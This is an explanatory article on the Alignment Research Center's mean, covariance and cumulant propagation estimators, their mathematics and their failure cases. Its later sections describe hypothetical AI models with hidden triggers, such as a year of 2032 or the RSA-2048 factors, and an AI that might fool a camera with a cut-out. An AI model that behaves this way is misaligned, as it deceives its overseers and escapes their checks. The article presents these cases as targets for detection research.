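# Mean propagation and covariance propagation: the Alignment Research Center's simple heuristic estimators

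## 2022: estimating a circuit's average output from means and covariances

Mean propagation and covariance propagation are two ways to estimate the average output of a circuit without running it. A circuit here is a fixed sequence of simple operations (gates) that turns inputs into an output. Mean propagation goes through the gates in order and calculates an average for each one from the averages of its inputs, treating those inputs as independent. Covariance propagation also tracks a variance for every gate, which measures how widely the gate's value spreads, and a covariance for every pair of gates, which measures how much their values rise and fall together.

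Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out both methods in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what their developers want as the systems grow more capable. They presented the methods as illustrations rather than finished tools. Their much broader project was to write down precise rules for the educated guesses that mathematicians and physicists make about quantities they cannot calculate. Machine learning motivated the project. Developers judge a neural network mostly by running it on many examples, so they learn little about failures too rare to appear in those examples.

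### The presumption of independence

Suppose you want to estimate the average of a product XY, knowing only the averages of X and Y. You could guess E[X]E[Y], where E means the average (the expected value). This is exactly right if X and Y are independent. Christiano and colleagues call this default guess the presumption of independence. Without more information, there is no reason to suppose that X and Y tend to rise together rather than move in opposite directions, so the guess seems almost inevitable if you have to make one. You can revise it if you later find a relation between X and Y. Christiano and colleagues did not claim that the rule was new. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated it as the "basic heuristic" in a 2012 blog post.

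Their main example also follows Tao. It is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes x have another prime at x + 2. The conjecture was still unproved in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, a new record according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026). The heuristic argument for the full conjecture starts from the fact that a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number two places further on has about the same probability of being prime. Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime, but if we presume independence, we can multiply to get 1/(ln N)². This gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. That number grows without limit, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many is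 1.

Chance is one source of error in this estimate. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the rule gives each candidate pair roughly a 1 in 100 chance, so we would expect about one pair. There are actually four, which is somewhat high but not enough to need an explanation beyond chance.

The more serious problem is that somebody may notice a connection between the two numbers. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of discovering such a connection.

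Parity also matters for twin primes, where it raises the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate, because x and x + 2 both avoid being multiples of 3 one time in three, whereas independence would give (2/3)², or 4/9. Together, all the known corrections of this type raise the estimate by about 30%. Without a proof, a further correction could still overturn it, though that would astonish number theorists.

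### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof works. Christiano and colleagues wanted a counterpart for guesses. A heuristic estimator, as they define it, is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. It returns one even with no arguments at all. It needs to accept a set because one proof settles a question and one heuristic argument does not: Alice may find a reason to think a quantity is large, Bob a reason to think it is small, and the estimator has to combine the two. They asked for six properties:

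- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs: a proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
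- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The conditions on irrelevance and on independence are informal, since nobody has precisely defined "irrelevant" or "a reason". Even so, the authors knew of no estimator that meets all six conditions, and simple candidates fail. Consider an estimator that accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Let A and B be two bits, each 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets the estimate 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of those products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is always 1, and the estimator violates linearity.

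"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" deliberately does not require that an extra valid argument always bring the estimate closer to the truth. For example, suppose we estimate A + B + C, where each term is +1 or −1, and start with a guess of 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has doubled the error. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can usually move the estimate away from the truth.

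### Why circuits, and why not just sample

Mathematical guesswork is hard to study in general, so Christiano and colleagues proposed starting with a narrower task. Given a Boolean circuit, whose gates handle only 0 and 1, the task is to estimate the probability that the output is 1 when each input is set by a fair coin flip. This probability is the fraction of input settings that make the output 1, whereas logicians already study whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables. They hoped the task would be a stepping stone, much as propositional logic (which has no "for all" or "there exists") is a stepping stone to richer logics. If nobody can pass uncertainty coherently from one gate to the next, there is little hope of doing so across the steps of a complicated argument.

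Another obvious way to estimate a circuit's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the circuit on random inputs and averages the results. It works very well for most purposes. If 1,000 random inputs all give 1, the circuit almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time. The authors concede that this is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because it isn't vulnerable to overlooked correlations.

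They still had two complaints about sampling. The first is that it is impractical for distinguishing very small probabilities. Telling 2⁻²⁵⁶ from 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while an argument from the circuit's structure can often separate them in exponentially less time. The second complaint matters more to them but is harder to make precise. Sampling gives evidence that some feature of the circuit makes it output 1, but doesn't identify the feature. If an adversary scrambled the wiring beyond recognition but kept the same input-output behaviour, sampling would give the same answer. A deductive estimate works out facts about the circuit's structure from its definition, then derives the average from them.

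A sampler that picks its inputs by a fixed pseudorandom formula is deterministic but explains as little as a random one, so randomness is not what separates sampling from deductive estimation. Wu's 2025 Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, builds on the 2022 paper and gives a formula that shows the difference. Suppose a circuit has 20 inputs, and so 1,048,576 possible settings, and that 100 of them are tried and all output 1. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A purely deductive estimator counts those 100 outputs as known and leaves all the others at 1/2, so the deductive estimate is 0.50005. That would be a foolish bet, and Wu agrees that inductive arguments are often more convincing. But the example isolates the kind of reasoning ARC wanted to formalise, in which an estimate changes a lot only when someone finds structure that accounts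 for the change.

### Mean propagation on Boolean circuits

The simplest deductive method applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Each input to the circuit gets probability 1/2. An AND gate whose inputs have probabilities p and q gets pq. An OR gate gets 1 − (1−p)(1−q), which is one minus the chance that both inputs are 0. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, gets p(1−q) + q(1−p). The probability at the last gate is the estimate, and the method takes one pass through the circuit.

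If no input and no gate feeds more than one later gate, this is exact, because the two inputs of every gate then depend on separate coin flips. Errors come from reuse. Consider AND(z₁, OR(z₁, z₂)):

- The OR gate gets 1 − (1/2)(1/2) = 3/4, which is correct.
- The AND gate gets (1/2)(3/4) = 3/8.

The true average is 1/2. The OR gate is 1 whenever z₁ is 1, so the circuit outputs z₁. Multiplication treats the OR gate as if it might be 0 while z₁ is 1, which cannot happen.

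Christiano and colleagues work through an example circuit that has three inputs and ends in an XOR of two AND gates. Mean propagation estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so its estimate for the XOR is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, a little under one half. The true probability is 2/8, because only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. The estimate is too high because the two AND gates share an input and so tend to agree, while the XOR outputs 1 only when they disagree.

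Reuse does not always make the estimate inaccurate. The cryptographic function SHA-256 is a large circuit that repeatedly mixes its bits, and under the same independence assumption, essentially every intermediate bit is a fair coin flip. Cryptographers design such functions to leave no exploitable pattern, so this default guess is hard to improve on. The method is unreliable because its output doesn't show whether a circuit is like SHA-256 or like the three-input example.

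### The same method with real numbers

The next step was to estimate the average output of an arithmetic circuit, whose gates add or multiply real numbers. Some wires carry constants, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Mean propagation carries over directly. The mean of a constant is the constant itself, and the mean of an input is 0. The estimate for a sum gate is the sum of its inputs' means, which introduces no new error because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, even when the terms are related. The estimate for a product gate is the product of its inputs' means, which is a guess.

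Mean propagation can fail at a single multiplication. It estimates the average of z·z, the square of an input, as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. In a circuit without constants, it estimates 0 for every gate, including the output. The authors thought the method "better than nothing" on typical circuits, but said that they could not easily define a sense in which that was provable, and did not pursue the question. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu gave squares as the standard case for revising the default guess, since a quantity that varies has a positive average square even if its own average is zero.

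### Covariance propagation

The repair begins with an identity:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

This rearranges the definition of covariance, so it is exact. For z·z it gives 0 × 0 + 1 = 1, the correct average. An estimator given every covariance would get the average of every product right.

The difficulty is keeping the covariances up to date. Once the circuit has computed XY, a later gate may multiply that result by some earlier quantity W, so the estimator needs Cov(XY, W). Write x, y and w for the amounts by which X, Y and W differ from their means. Multiplying out gives

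Cov(XY, W) = E[X]Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W) + E[xyw].

The first two terms use only means and covariances already computed. The term E[xyw] is a three-way interaction that pairwise covariances do not determine. Christiano and colleagues estimate it by treating X, Y and W as jointly Gaussian, which means they follow the many-variable version of the bell curve. That distribution is symmetric about its centre, so reversing the signs of x, y and w together leaves the probabilities unchanged but flips the sign of xyw. Under this assumption E[xyw] = 0, and the term drops out.

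The variance of XY needs a similar assumption, this time about E[x²y²], which for Gaussian variables equals Var(X)Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y)². The full set of rules is then:

| Gate | Mean | Covariance with an earlier gate W | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant c | c | 0 | 0 |
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X + Y | E[X] + E[Y] | Cov(X, W) + Cov(Y, W) | Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y) |
| XY | E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) | E[X]Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W) | E[X]²Var(Y) + E[Y]²Var(X) + 2E[X]E[Y]Cov(X, Y) + Var(X)Var(Y) + Cov(X, Y)² |

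Given correct numbers for X and Y, only the covariance and variance of a product can introduce an error. (Engineers use the name "covariance propagation" for a different and usually linearised calculation, which approximates a function by its slope near the mean, as in TU Delft's *Mean and variance propagation laws*.)

The paper's example is (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation multiplies the factors' means, 0 and 1, and so estimates the product's mean as 0. Covariance propagation also adds the covariance between the factors. This covariance is 1, because both factors contain z₂, which has variance 1, and adding the constant 1 or the independent input z₁ doesn't change it. The estimate is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Expanding the brackets confirms that this is the true mean, since z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ all average 0 and z₂²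 averages 1. Covariance propagation is exact for this circuit because both factors are sums of Gaussian inputs and constants, so they are jointly Gaussian, as the method assumes.

### Why Gaussian?

The paper justifies the Gaussian mainly by maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the Gaussian has the most entropy of all distributions with given means and covariances. Choosing it therefore assumes as little as possible beyond those means and covariances. The paper also argues that if the true distribution isn't Gaussian, it is not at all clear whether to expect the difference to raise or lower the answer. The same reasoning supported the estimate E[X]E[Y].

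Wu describes the procedure as repeating two steps. The first applies the next operation to the current Gaussian exactly, and the second replaces the result with the closest Gaussian, which is the one with the same means and covariances. He notes that this resembles assumed density filtering, an established statistical technique that makes the same simplification after each new measurement.

Filan asked why ARC had not adopted maximum entropy everywhere. Xu replied that they had tried many versions and found all of them unsatisfying. His first objection starts from a circuit that outputs two fair bits, A and B. Suppose we add a gate that computes A AND B and connects to nothing else. Maximizing entropy over all the wires pushes the new gate closer to 50/50, which requires raising the probabilities of A and B and making them correlated. A useless gate at the end of the circuit therefore changes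 the estimates at the beginning. A deduction should run forward from its premises, as covariance propagation does, since later gates never revise its earlier estimates. Xu also doubted that any efficient method could keep a consistent distribution over all the states of a circuit, because that problem is known to be extremely hard for some circuits.

The Gaussian assumption may be far from the truth, though, and a few multiplications are enough to break it. For example, the true average of z⁴ is 3. If a circuit squares z and then squares the result, covariance propagation correctly estimates 3. If the circuit instead multiplies by z one step at a time, covariance propagation estimates the covariance of z³ with z as 1, when it is actually 3, and so estimates the average of z⁴ as 1. Since both circuits compute the same function, a third circuit that subtracts the second result from the first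 always outputs 0, yet covariance propagation estimates its average as 2. Mean propagation correctly estimates 0, but only because it wrongly estimates 0 for both z⁴ results and the errors cancel.

### What the authors claimed

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that its estimates were often "much more reasonable" than those of mean propagation. They published no figures from those trials and proved no guarantee. They said it is easy to construct circuits on which the method does worse than no estimate at all. They could have proved something about circuits drawn from a particular random distribution, but they expected such a result to depend heavily on the distribution and to have no obvious relevance to any realistic circuit. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents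 a later result of roughly that type for neural networks with random weights.

Covariance propagation also takes longer than mean propagation, which needs only a single pass through the circuit. A circuit with n gates has about n²/2 pairs of gates, so the running time grows with the square of the circuit's size. To reduce this, the estimator can take a list of the pairs worth tracking and set every other covariance to zero. Such a list is an argument in the paper's sense: adding pairs can change the estimate, and lists from several people can be merged. The same idea extends to larger groups of gates through statistics called cumulants, but the resulting estimator sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square.

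## 2022: cumulant propagation and the problem of negative squares

Covariance propagation gets the average of z⁴ right if a circuit squares z twice, but wrong if the circuit multiplies by z one step at a time. Applying the covariance rules of Christiano and colleagues by hand to the step-by-step circuit shows where the error comes from:

- The gate a = z·z has mean 1, and its covariance with z is 0 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.
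- The gate b = a·z has mean 1 × 0 + 0 = 0, and its covariance with z is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.
- The gate b·z has mean 0 × 0 + 1 = 1.

The covariance between b and z should be 3, but the rule for products dropped a three-way term, which here is the average of (z² − 1)·z·z, or 3 − 1 = 2. Pairwise covariances don't determine this term. The covariance between z² and z is 0, even though z completely determines z². To get this circuit right, an estimator has to track some information about three quantities at once.

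### Joint cumulants

The 2022 paper handles such terms with joint cumulants, a standard family of statistics. The joint cumulant of one variable, κ(X), is its mean, and the joint cumulant of two, κ(X, Y), is their covariance. For larger groups the definition comes from a formula for the average of a product. List every way of dividing the variables into groups (every partition). For each partition, multiply together the cumulants of its groups. The average of the product is the sum of all these results:

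E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = Σ (over partitions) ∏ (over groups in the partition) κ(group).

Two variables have two partitions, so the formula reads E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y), which is the identity behind covariance propagation. Three variables have five partitions. Four of them involve only means and covariances, so moving those to the other side leaves the third cumulant:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

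The formula for four variables gives the fourth cumulant in the same way, and so on for higher orders. Each cumulant is the part of the average that smaller groups of variables do not account for. Suppose X and Y are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so their covariance is 0. But XYZ always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. For the three quantities z², z and z, the formula gives 3 − 0 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 2, which is the amount covariance propagation missed.

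The presumption of independence is the guess that κ(X, Y) = 0 when nobody has noticed a relation between X and Y. Christiano and colleagues extend this guess to larger groups. They say that n variables have "no n-way interactions" if every cumulant that involves all of them and no other variables is zero, including cumulants in which a variable appears more than once. They propose assuming this by default and revising the assumption if someone notices an interaction. Two bounded variables have no 2-way interactions exactly when they are independent.

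Gaussian variables have no cumulants beyond the second, so for three variables the new default is the same as the Gaussian assumption in covariance propagation. For four variables, the two differ when the estimator already has values for some nonzero third cumulants. The new default uses these cumulants to estimate E[XYZW], while a Gaussian guess ignores them. The authors believed that using them was much better, but did not make this claim precise.

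### The algorithm

Cumulant propagation goes through the gates in order, as covariance propagation does, and computes cumulants that involve each new gate and earlier ones. A constant has itself as its mean, and all its other cumulants are 0. For an input the only nonzero cumulant is its variance, 1. Sums are easy, because κ(a + b, R) = κ(a, R) + κ(b, R), where R stands for any list of other gates. The rule for products comes from comparing the partition formula for (ab) times the gates in R with the formula for a times b times the gates in R:

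κ(ab, R) = κ(a, b, R) + Σ κ(a, S)κ(b, T).

The sum runs over every way to split R into two lists S and T, either of which may be empty. If R is a single gate W, this gives E[a]Cov(b, W) + E[b]Cov(a, W) plus the three-way cumulant κ(a, b, W), so it is the old covariance rule with the missing term put back. (The paper's pseudocode prints the first factor's gate, x_a, in both factors of the sum. The second should be x_b, or the rule would ignore one of the two numbers it is multiplying.)

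This rule is exact. Errors arise only when it requires a cumulant that the estimator does not track, because the estimator substitutes 0 for that cumulant.

To correct its estimate for the step-by-step z⁴ circuit, the estimator has to track κ(a, z, z), where a = z·z. The product rule expands this into κ(z, z, z, z), which is 0 for a Gaussian input, plus a product of two cumulants for each way of dividing the other two copies of z between the factors of a. If both copies go with the same factor, the product is a mean times a third cumulant, which is also 0. There are two ways to put one copy with each factor, and each contributes 1 × 1, so κ(a, z, z) = 2. The covariance between b = a·z and z is then 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which gives the correct mean of 3 at the last gate.

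Christiano and colleagues wrote that in practice their estimates kept improving as they tracked higher cumulants, though this required more computation. They did not report the experiments. They offered the algorithm mainly as a concrete picture of what a heuristic argument might look like, and did not argue that it could express many realistic arguments.

### Advice and running time

The computation required grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs of gates, 167 million triples and 42 billion groups of four. Most of their cumulants may be tiny or irrelevant to the output. In the z⁴ example, five numbers are enough: the variance of z, the mean of z², the three-way cumulant of z², z and z, the covariance of z³ with z, and the mean of z⁴.

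Cumulant propagation can therefore take a list of groups to track, just as covariance propagation can take a list of pairs. The paper calls such a list "advice". With a list of pairs no longer than the circuit, covariance propagation runs in time proportional to the circuit's size instead of its square. As the list grows to cover every pair, the estimate converges to that of full covariance propagation. How fast it converges depends on the circuit and on whether the list includes the pairs that matter.

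Advice helps more with high-order cumulants, where it can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial. The pseudocode as printed sums over every split of R, and the number of splits doubles with each extra gate in the group. Skipping the terms that are zero reduces the total to roughly the square of the list's length. The advice also doesn't need a single cutoff order, since a list can include one group of ten gates and no other group larger than two. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a later version for neural networks that similarly keeps selected parts of the cumulants one order above its nominal limit.

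### Negative squares

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all the properties they wanted except respect for proofs. It can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, even though it is very easy to prove that the square of a real number is never negative.

The simplest case needs only covariances. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator knows that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and is not tracking Cov(X, Z). Now it has to estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out gives

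1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

Filling in 0 for the missing covariance gives −1.2. But X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other. Given the two known covariances, the third must be between 0.62 and 1, so the true average is between 0.04 and 0.8.

Maximum entropy fills in the missing entry with Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Y) = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. A real distribution has these covariances, so no square can have a negative average under it. The guess also matches what Tao calls the "advanced heuristic", which treats two things as independent after accounting for the known reason they are related, provided you suspect no further connection. Here, X and Z are related through Y. The authors thought 0.81 was quite likely the right default.

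The error gets worse in longer chains. Suppose five variables have variance 1, each has covariance 0.9 with its neighbours, and the estimator tracks nothing else. If it fills in zeros for the other covariances, it estimates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ as 5 − 4 × 1.8 = −2.2. Maximum entropy fills in 0.9² for variables two steps apart, 0.9³ for three and 0.9⁴ for four, which gives about 1.06. With 100 variables, filling in zeros would give −78.2.

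Tracking every covariance fixes these examples and takes only quadratic time, so you could reasonably consider them minor. The researchers still considered the failure a problem, but they were more worried about higher cumulants, where they knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown.

Their example is a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0, fourth cumulant 100 and fifth cumulant 0. The estimator is not tracking the sixth, so it sets it to 0. The partition formula then gives E[X⁶] = 15 × 100 + 15 = 1,515. The fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) sets out, so E[X⁴] = 103. The average of (100X − X³)² is therefore

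10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

The paper prints −8,485, because it uses 100 for E[X⁴]. Either way, the average of a square is badly negative.

The sixth cumulant in this example cannot be close to 0. Amoretti and Brattan (2026), in *Staying positive*, derived a lower bound on it while studying random noise in physics. For a symmetric distribution with variance 1, the sixth cumulant is at least κ₄² − 9κ₄ − 6, where κ₄ is the fourth cumulant. If κ₄ = 100, the bound is 9,094. The bound allows a sixth cumulant of 0 when κ₄ is between about −0.6 and 9.6, so an estimator applied only to distributions that depart mildly from the Gaussian might never produce this particular contradiction.

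### Why the cumulants cannot just stop

Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 is sometimes possible, but setting all cumulants beyond some order to 0 is possible only if the distribution is Gaussian. This follows from a theorem that Józef Marcinkiewicz published in 1939. The characteristic function of X is the average of e^(itX) as a function of t, and it determines the distribution. Apart from fixed factors, the cumulants are the coefficients in the power series of its logarithm. If they were all 0 beyond some order, that logarithm would be a polynomial. Lukacs (1958), in *Some Extensions of a Theorem of Marcinkiewicz*, gives the theorem in its usual form, which is that the exponential of a polynomial of degree greater than 2 cannot be a characteristic function. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* supplies the extra step needed for cumulants, since a list of coefficients does not always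 determine a function.

If cumulant propagation tracks a nonzero third or fourth cumulant and sets all cumulants above some order to 0, no random variable has the resulting cumulants. Raising the cut-off only moves the contradiction to a higher order. Full covariance propagation avoids it because there is a Gaussian with the covariances it tracks.

The tracked cumulants may still belong to a genuine distribution. Amoretti and Brattan calculate the probability density that would result from a variance of 1, a fourth cumulant of −1.2 and all other cumulants equal to 0. It is negative at distances of roughly 3.0 to 4.5 from the centre. But they also give a genuine distribution with the same variance and fourth cumulant, made by adding Gaussian noise to a random step up or down of fixed size. Its higher cumulants are not all 0. In practice, it matters whether setting them to 0 causes a large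 error in the particular average being estimated, and Marcinkiewicz's theorem does not settle that.

### Attempted repairs

The obvious fix is to replace a negative estimate with 0 whenever someone supplies a proof that the quantity is a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues found this highly unsatisfying. It discards all the work that went into the estimate and returns the lowest value that a sum of squares can take. In the three-variable example, 0 is too low to be possible, since the true average is at least 0.04. A simple version of the fix also breaks linearity, because the square would get the estimate 0 while the estimates for the terms that make it up would still add to −1.2.

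Alternatively, the estimator could ignore the covariances that cause trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, with Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1 and no other known relations. Cumulant propagation estimates E[ABCD] as 1 × 1 = 1, while an estimator that ignored the covariances would give 0. The authors thought that the covariances were strong evidence about the product, and that if an estimator dropped evidence like this, it would be hard to justify keeping any other evidence.

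The remaining option is maximum entropy, which worked well for the chain. It fails in the example with a fourth cumulant of 100, because no distribution with the required cumulants has the most entropy. Giving a standard normal variable a one-in-a-million chance of being 100 instead adds 100 to E[X⁴] and a million to E[X⁶], but hardly changes the variance or the entropy. A one-in-ten-billion chance of being 1,000 also adds 100 to E[X⁴], but it changes the entropy even less and adds 100 million to E[X⁶]. As the extreme value gets larger and rarer in this way, the entropy rises towards that of a Gaussian and the sixth cumulant tends to infinity, which the paper does not consider a workable default.

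In other cases a maximum exists, but finding it takes too much computation. Suppose you know the joint distribution of every set of five among six variables, and want the average of the product of all six. Maximum entropy gives a definite answer, but the authors did not know how to approximate it in polynomial time.

ARC's researchers wanted an estimator that used the same evidence as cumulant propagation and also respected proofs that a quantity is a sum of squares. Such proofs are restricted but powerful, and the researchers thought that respecting them would be a major step. They also suspected a link to a fault in the Boolean case, where cumulant propagation can estimate probabilities below 0 or above 1. The link is plausible because a bit equals its own square, so the probability that a circuit outputs 1 is the average of a square.

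### Two open problems

A good estimator might not need to fill in missing cumulants, so the paper also describes two problems that do not mention them. In both, the answer is a long sum that cannot be negative, and the estimator has time to add up only some of its terms.

One is to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it could be a table of covariances, its permanent is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, but the sum of only some of the products can be. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else has six products. They are 1, three copies of 1/4 and two copies of −1/8, so the permanent is 1.5. If you had computed only the two negative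 products, your running total would be −1/4.

Guessing 0 at that point assumes that the terms you have not seen exactly cancel the ones you have. The paper gives a better answer for the special case where the choices behind the known terms commute, meaning that applying them as rearrangements in either order gives the same result, but it gives no way to extend that answer to the general case. The problem is close to estimating the average of (X₁X₂…Xₙ)² for Gaussian variables, which is the same sum except that each term is multiplied by a power of 2. Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate there for much the same reason.

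The other problem is to estimate the variance of every output of a linear circuit, which multiplies m independent Gaussian inputs by a matrix A to get m intermediate values, then multiplies those by a matrix B to get m outputs. Ordinary matrix multiplication gives the exact variances, but the goal was a significantly faster method. Sparse covariance propagation picks about m pairs of intermediate values, computes their covariances and treats the others as 0, all in time proportional to m². This can be very accurate if, for example, each row of A is a slightly rotated copy of the row before, because the covariances then shrink quickly as the rows get farther apart. But if an output adds the intermediate values with alternating signs, its estimated variance can be negative, as in the five-variable chain.

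Maximum entropy solves the chain in linear time. It is also fast when the known pairs form a tree, a pattern with no loops. For an arbitrary list of pairs, the authors did not know whether any fast method could beat a guess of 0. They wrote that if none could, they would have to question some of their optimism about producing sensible estimates from partial calculations. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for solving either of two problems drawn from this case. The first was to find a fast way to tell whether a partly filled table could be completed into a positive semidefinite matrix. The second was to find a fast way to produce such a completion when the known entries come from an actual matrix A, which guarantees that one exists.

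## 2023 to 2025: from coherent estimates to competing with sampling

The matrix prizes were pure mathematics, but ARC wanted to use its estimators to find failures too rare to show up in testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC hoped to catch such a model by reasoning from its weights, the numbers set during training.

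### Rare catastrophes

In Wu's setup, an AI model works as a research assistant, reading project descriptions and proposing actions. Another program, the catastrophe detector, reads each action and outputs 1 if carrying it out would cause large-scale harm. Wu assumes that the detector is always right but too slow to check everything the model proposes. The task is to estimate how often the detector would output 1 when the project descriptions come from a known distribution. The model and the detector together form one very large circuit, so this is the 2022 problem of estimating a circuit's average output, with an average very close to zero.

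In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, assumes a budget of 10,000 runs. With that budget, sampling could not distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a trillion.

Knowing something about the structure can help enormously. In an example from Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the model has shown that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find that out, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and then you multiply. (Three million is on the low side, since a million runs miss a one-in-a-million condition completely more than a third of the time. Ten times as many would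 still be nowhere near 10¹⁸.)

All of the saving comes from assuming independence, which may not hold for real inputs. Matolcsi imagines an AI that goes wrong when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, with each property occurring in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three at once is 8 × 10⁻¹². But if a tenth of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the true probability would be 2.5 million times higher, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. According to Matolcsi, ARC answered that an estimator only has to do as well as the model, so it needs to account for the correlation only if the model's weights reflect it. He thought this reasonable, but couldn't see how it would lead to useful forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour.

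ARC also wanted to train models against the estimates. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves and trains the model on them. In ARC's version, one process adjusts the distribution of inputs to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe while another adjusts the model to lower it, and neither has to find a bad input. Matolcsi's hardest case for this is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any distribution that people could write down would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for this case.

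### Normal behaviour for abnormal reasons

Wu illustrates the other intended use, mechanistic anomaly detection, with a story from earlier ARC work. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its developers can see the vault only through a camera, so they train the AI to choose plans after which the camera shows a diamond. They understand the burglaries in the training data well enough to be sure that the diamond really stays in the vault. Then a burglary occurs that is too complicated for them to understand, and the AI responds with a plan they can't understand either. A reliable forecasting program predicts that the camera will show a diamond. That could be because the plan stops the burglars, or because it puts a cardboard cut-out in front of the lens while they steal the real diamond.

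A good heuristic estimator might distinguish these cases. The developers look for an argument from which the estimator correctly predicts diamonds on camera during training, then apply the same argument to the new plan. If the estimator again predicts a diamond, the diamond appears on camera for the same reasons as in training. If it doesn't, the diamond appears for a different reason, and the developers reject the plan.

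An honest plan with a new kind of lock would also set off this alarm. Wu relays a possible remedy, installing several cameras. The cameras would still agree if the lock were merely new, but tampering can easily make them show different things. The developers would then reject a plan only if some argument that explains the training cases also predicts that the cameras will disagree in the new case. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned this hoped-for approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has put it "mostly on the back burner".

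### Errors that nobody could predict

For either use, people would have to trust estimates they could not check, and the six properties from 2022 had not led to a trustworthy estimator. In 2024, ARC researchers proposed the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before you do any arithmetic, your best guess for each digit is 4.5, which makes 90 in total. If you then calculate that the digit for √101 is 5, your guess rises to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. You can expect the guess to move at each step, but not in a particular direction, because if you could predict the direction, you should already have adjusted the guess.

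Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The researchers asked that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

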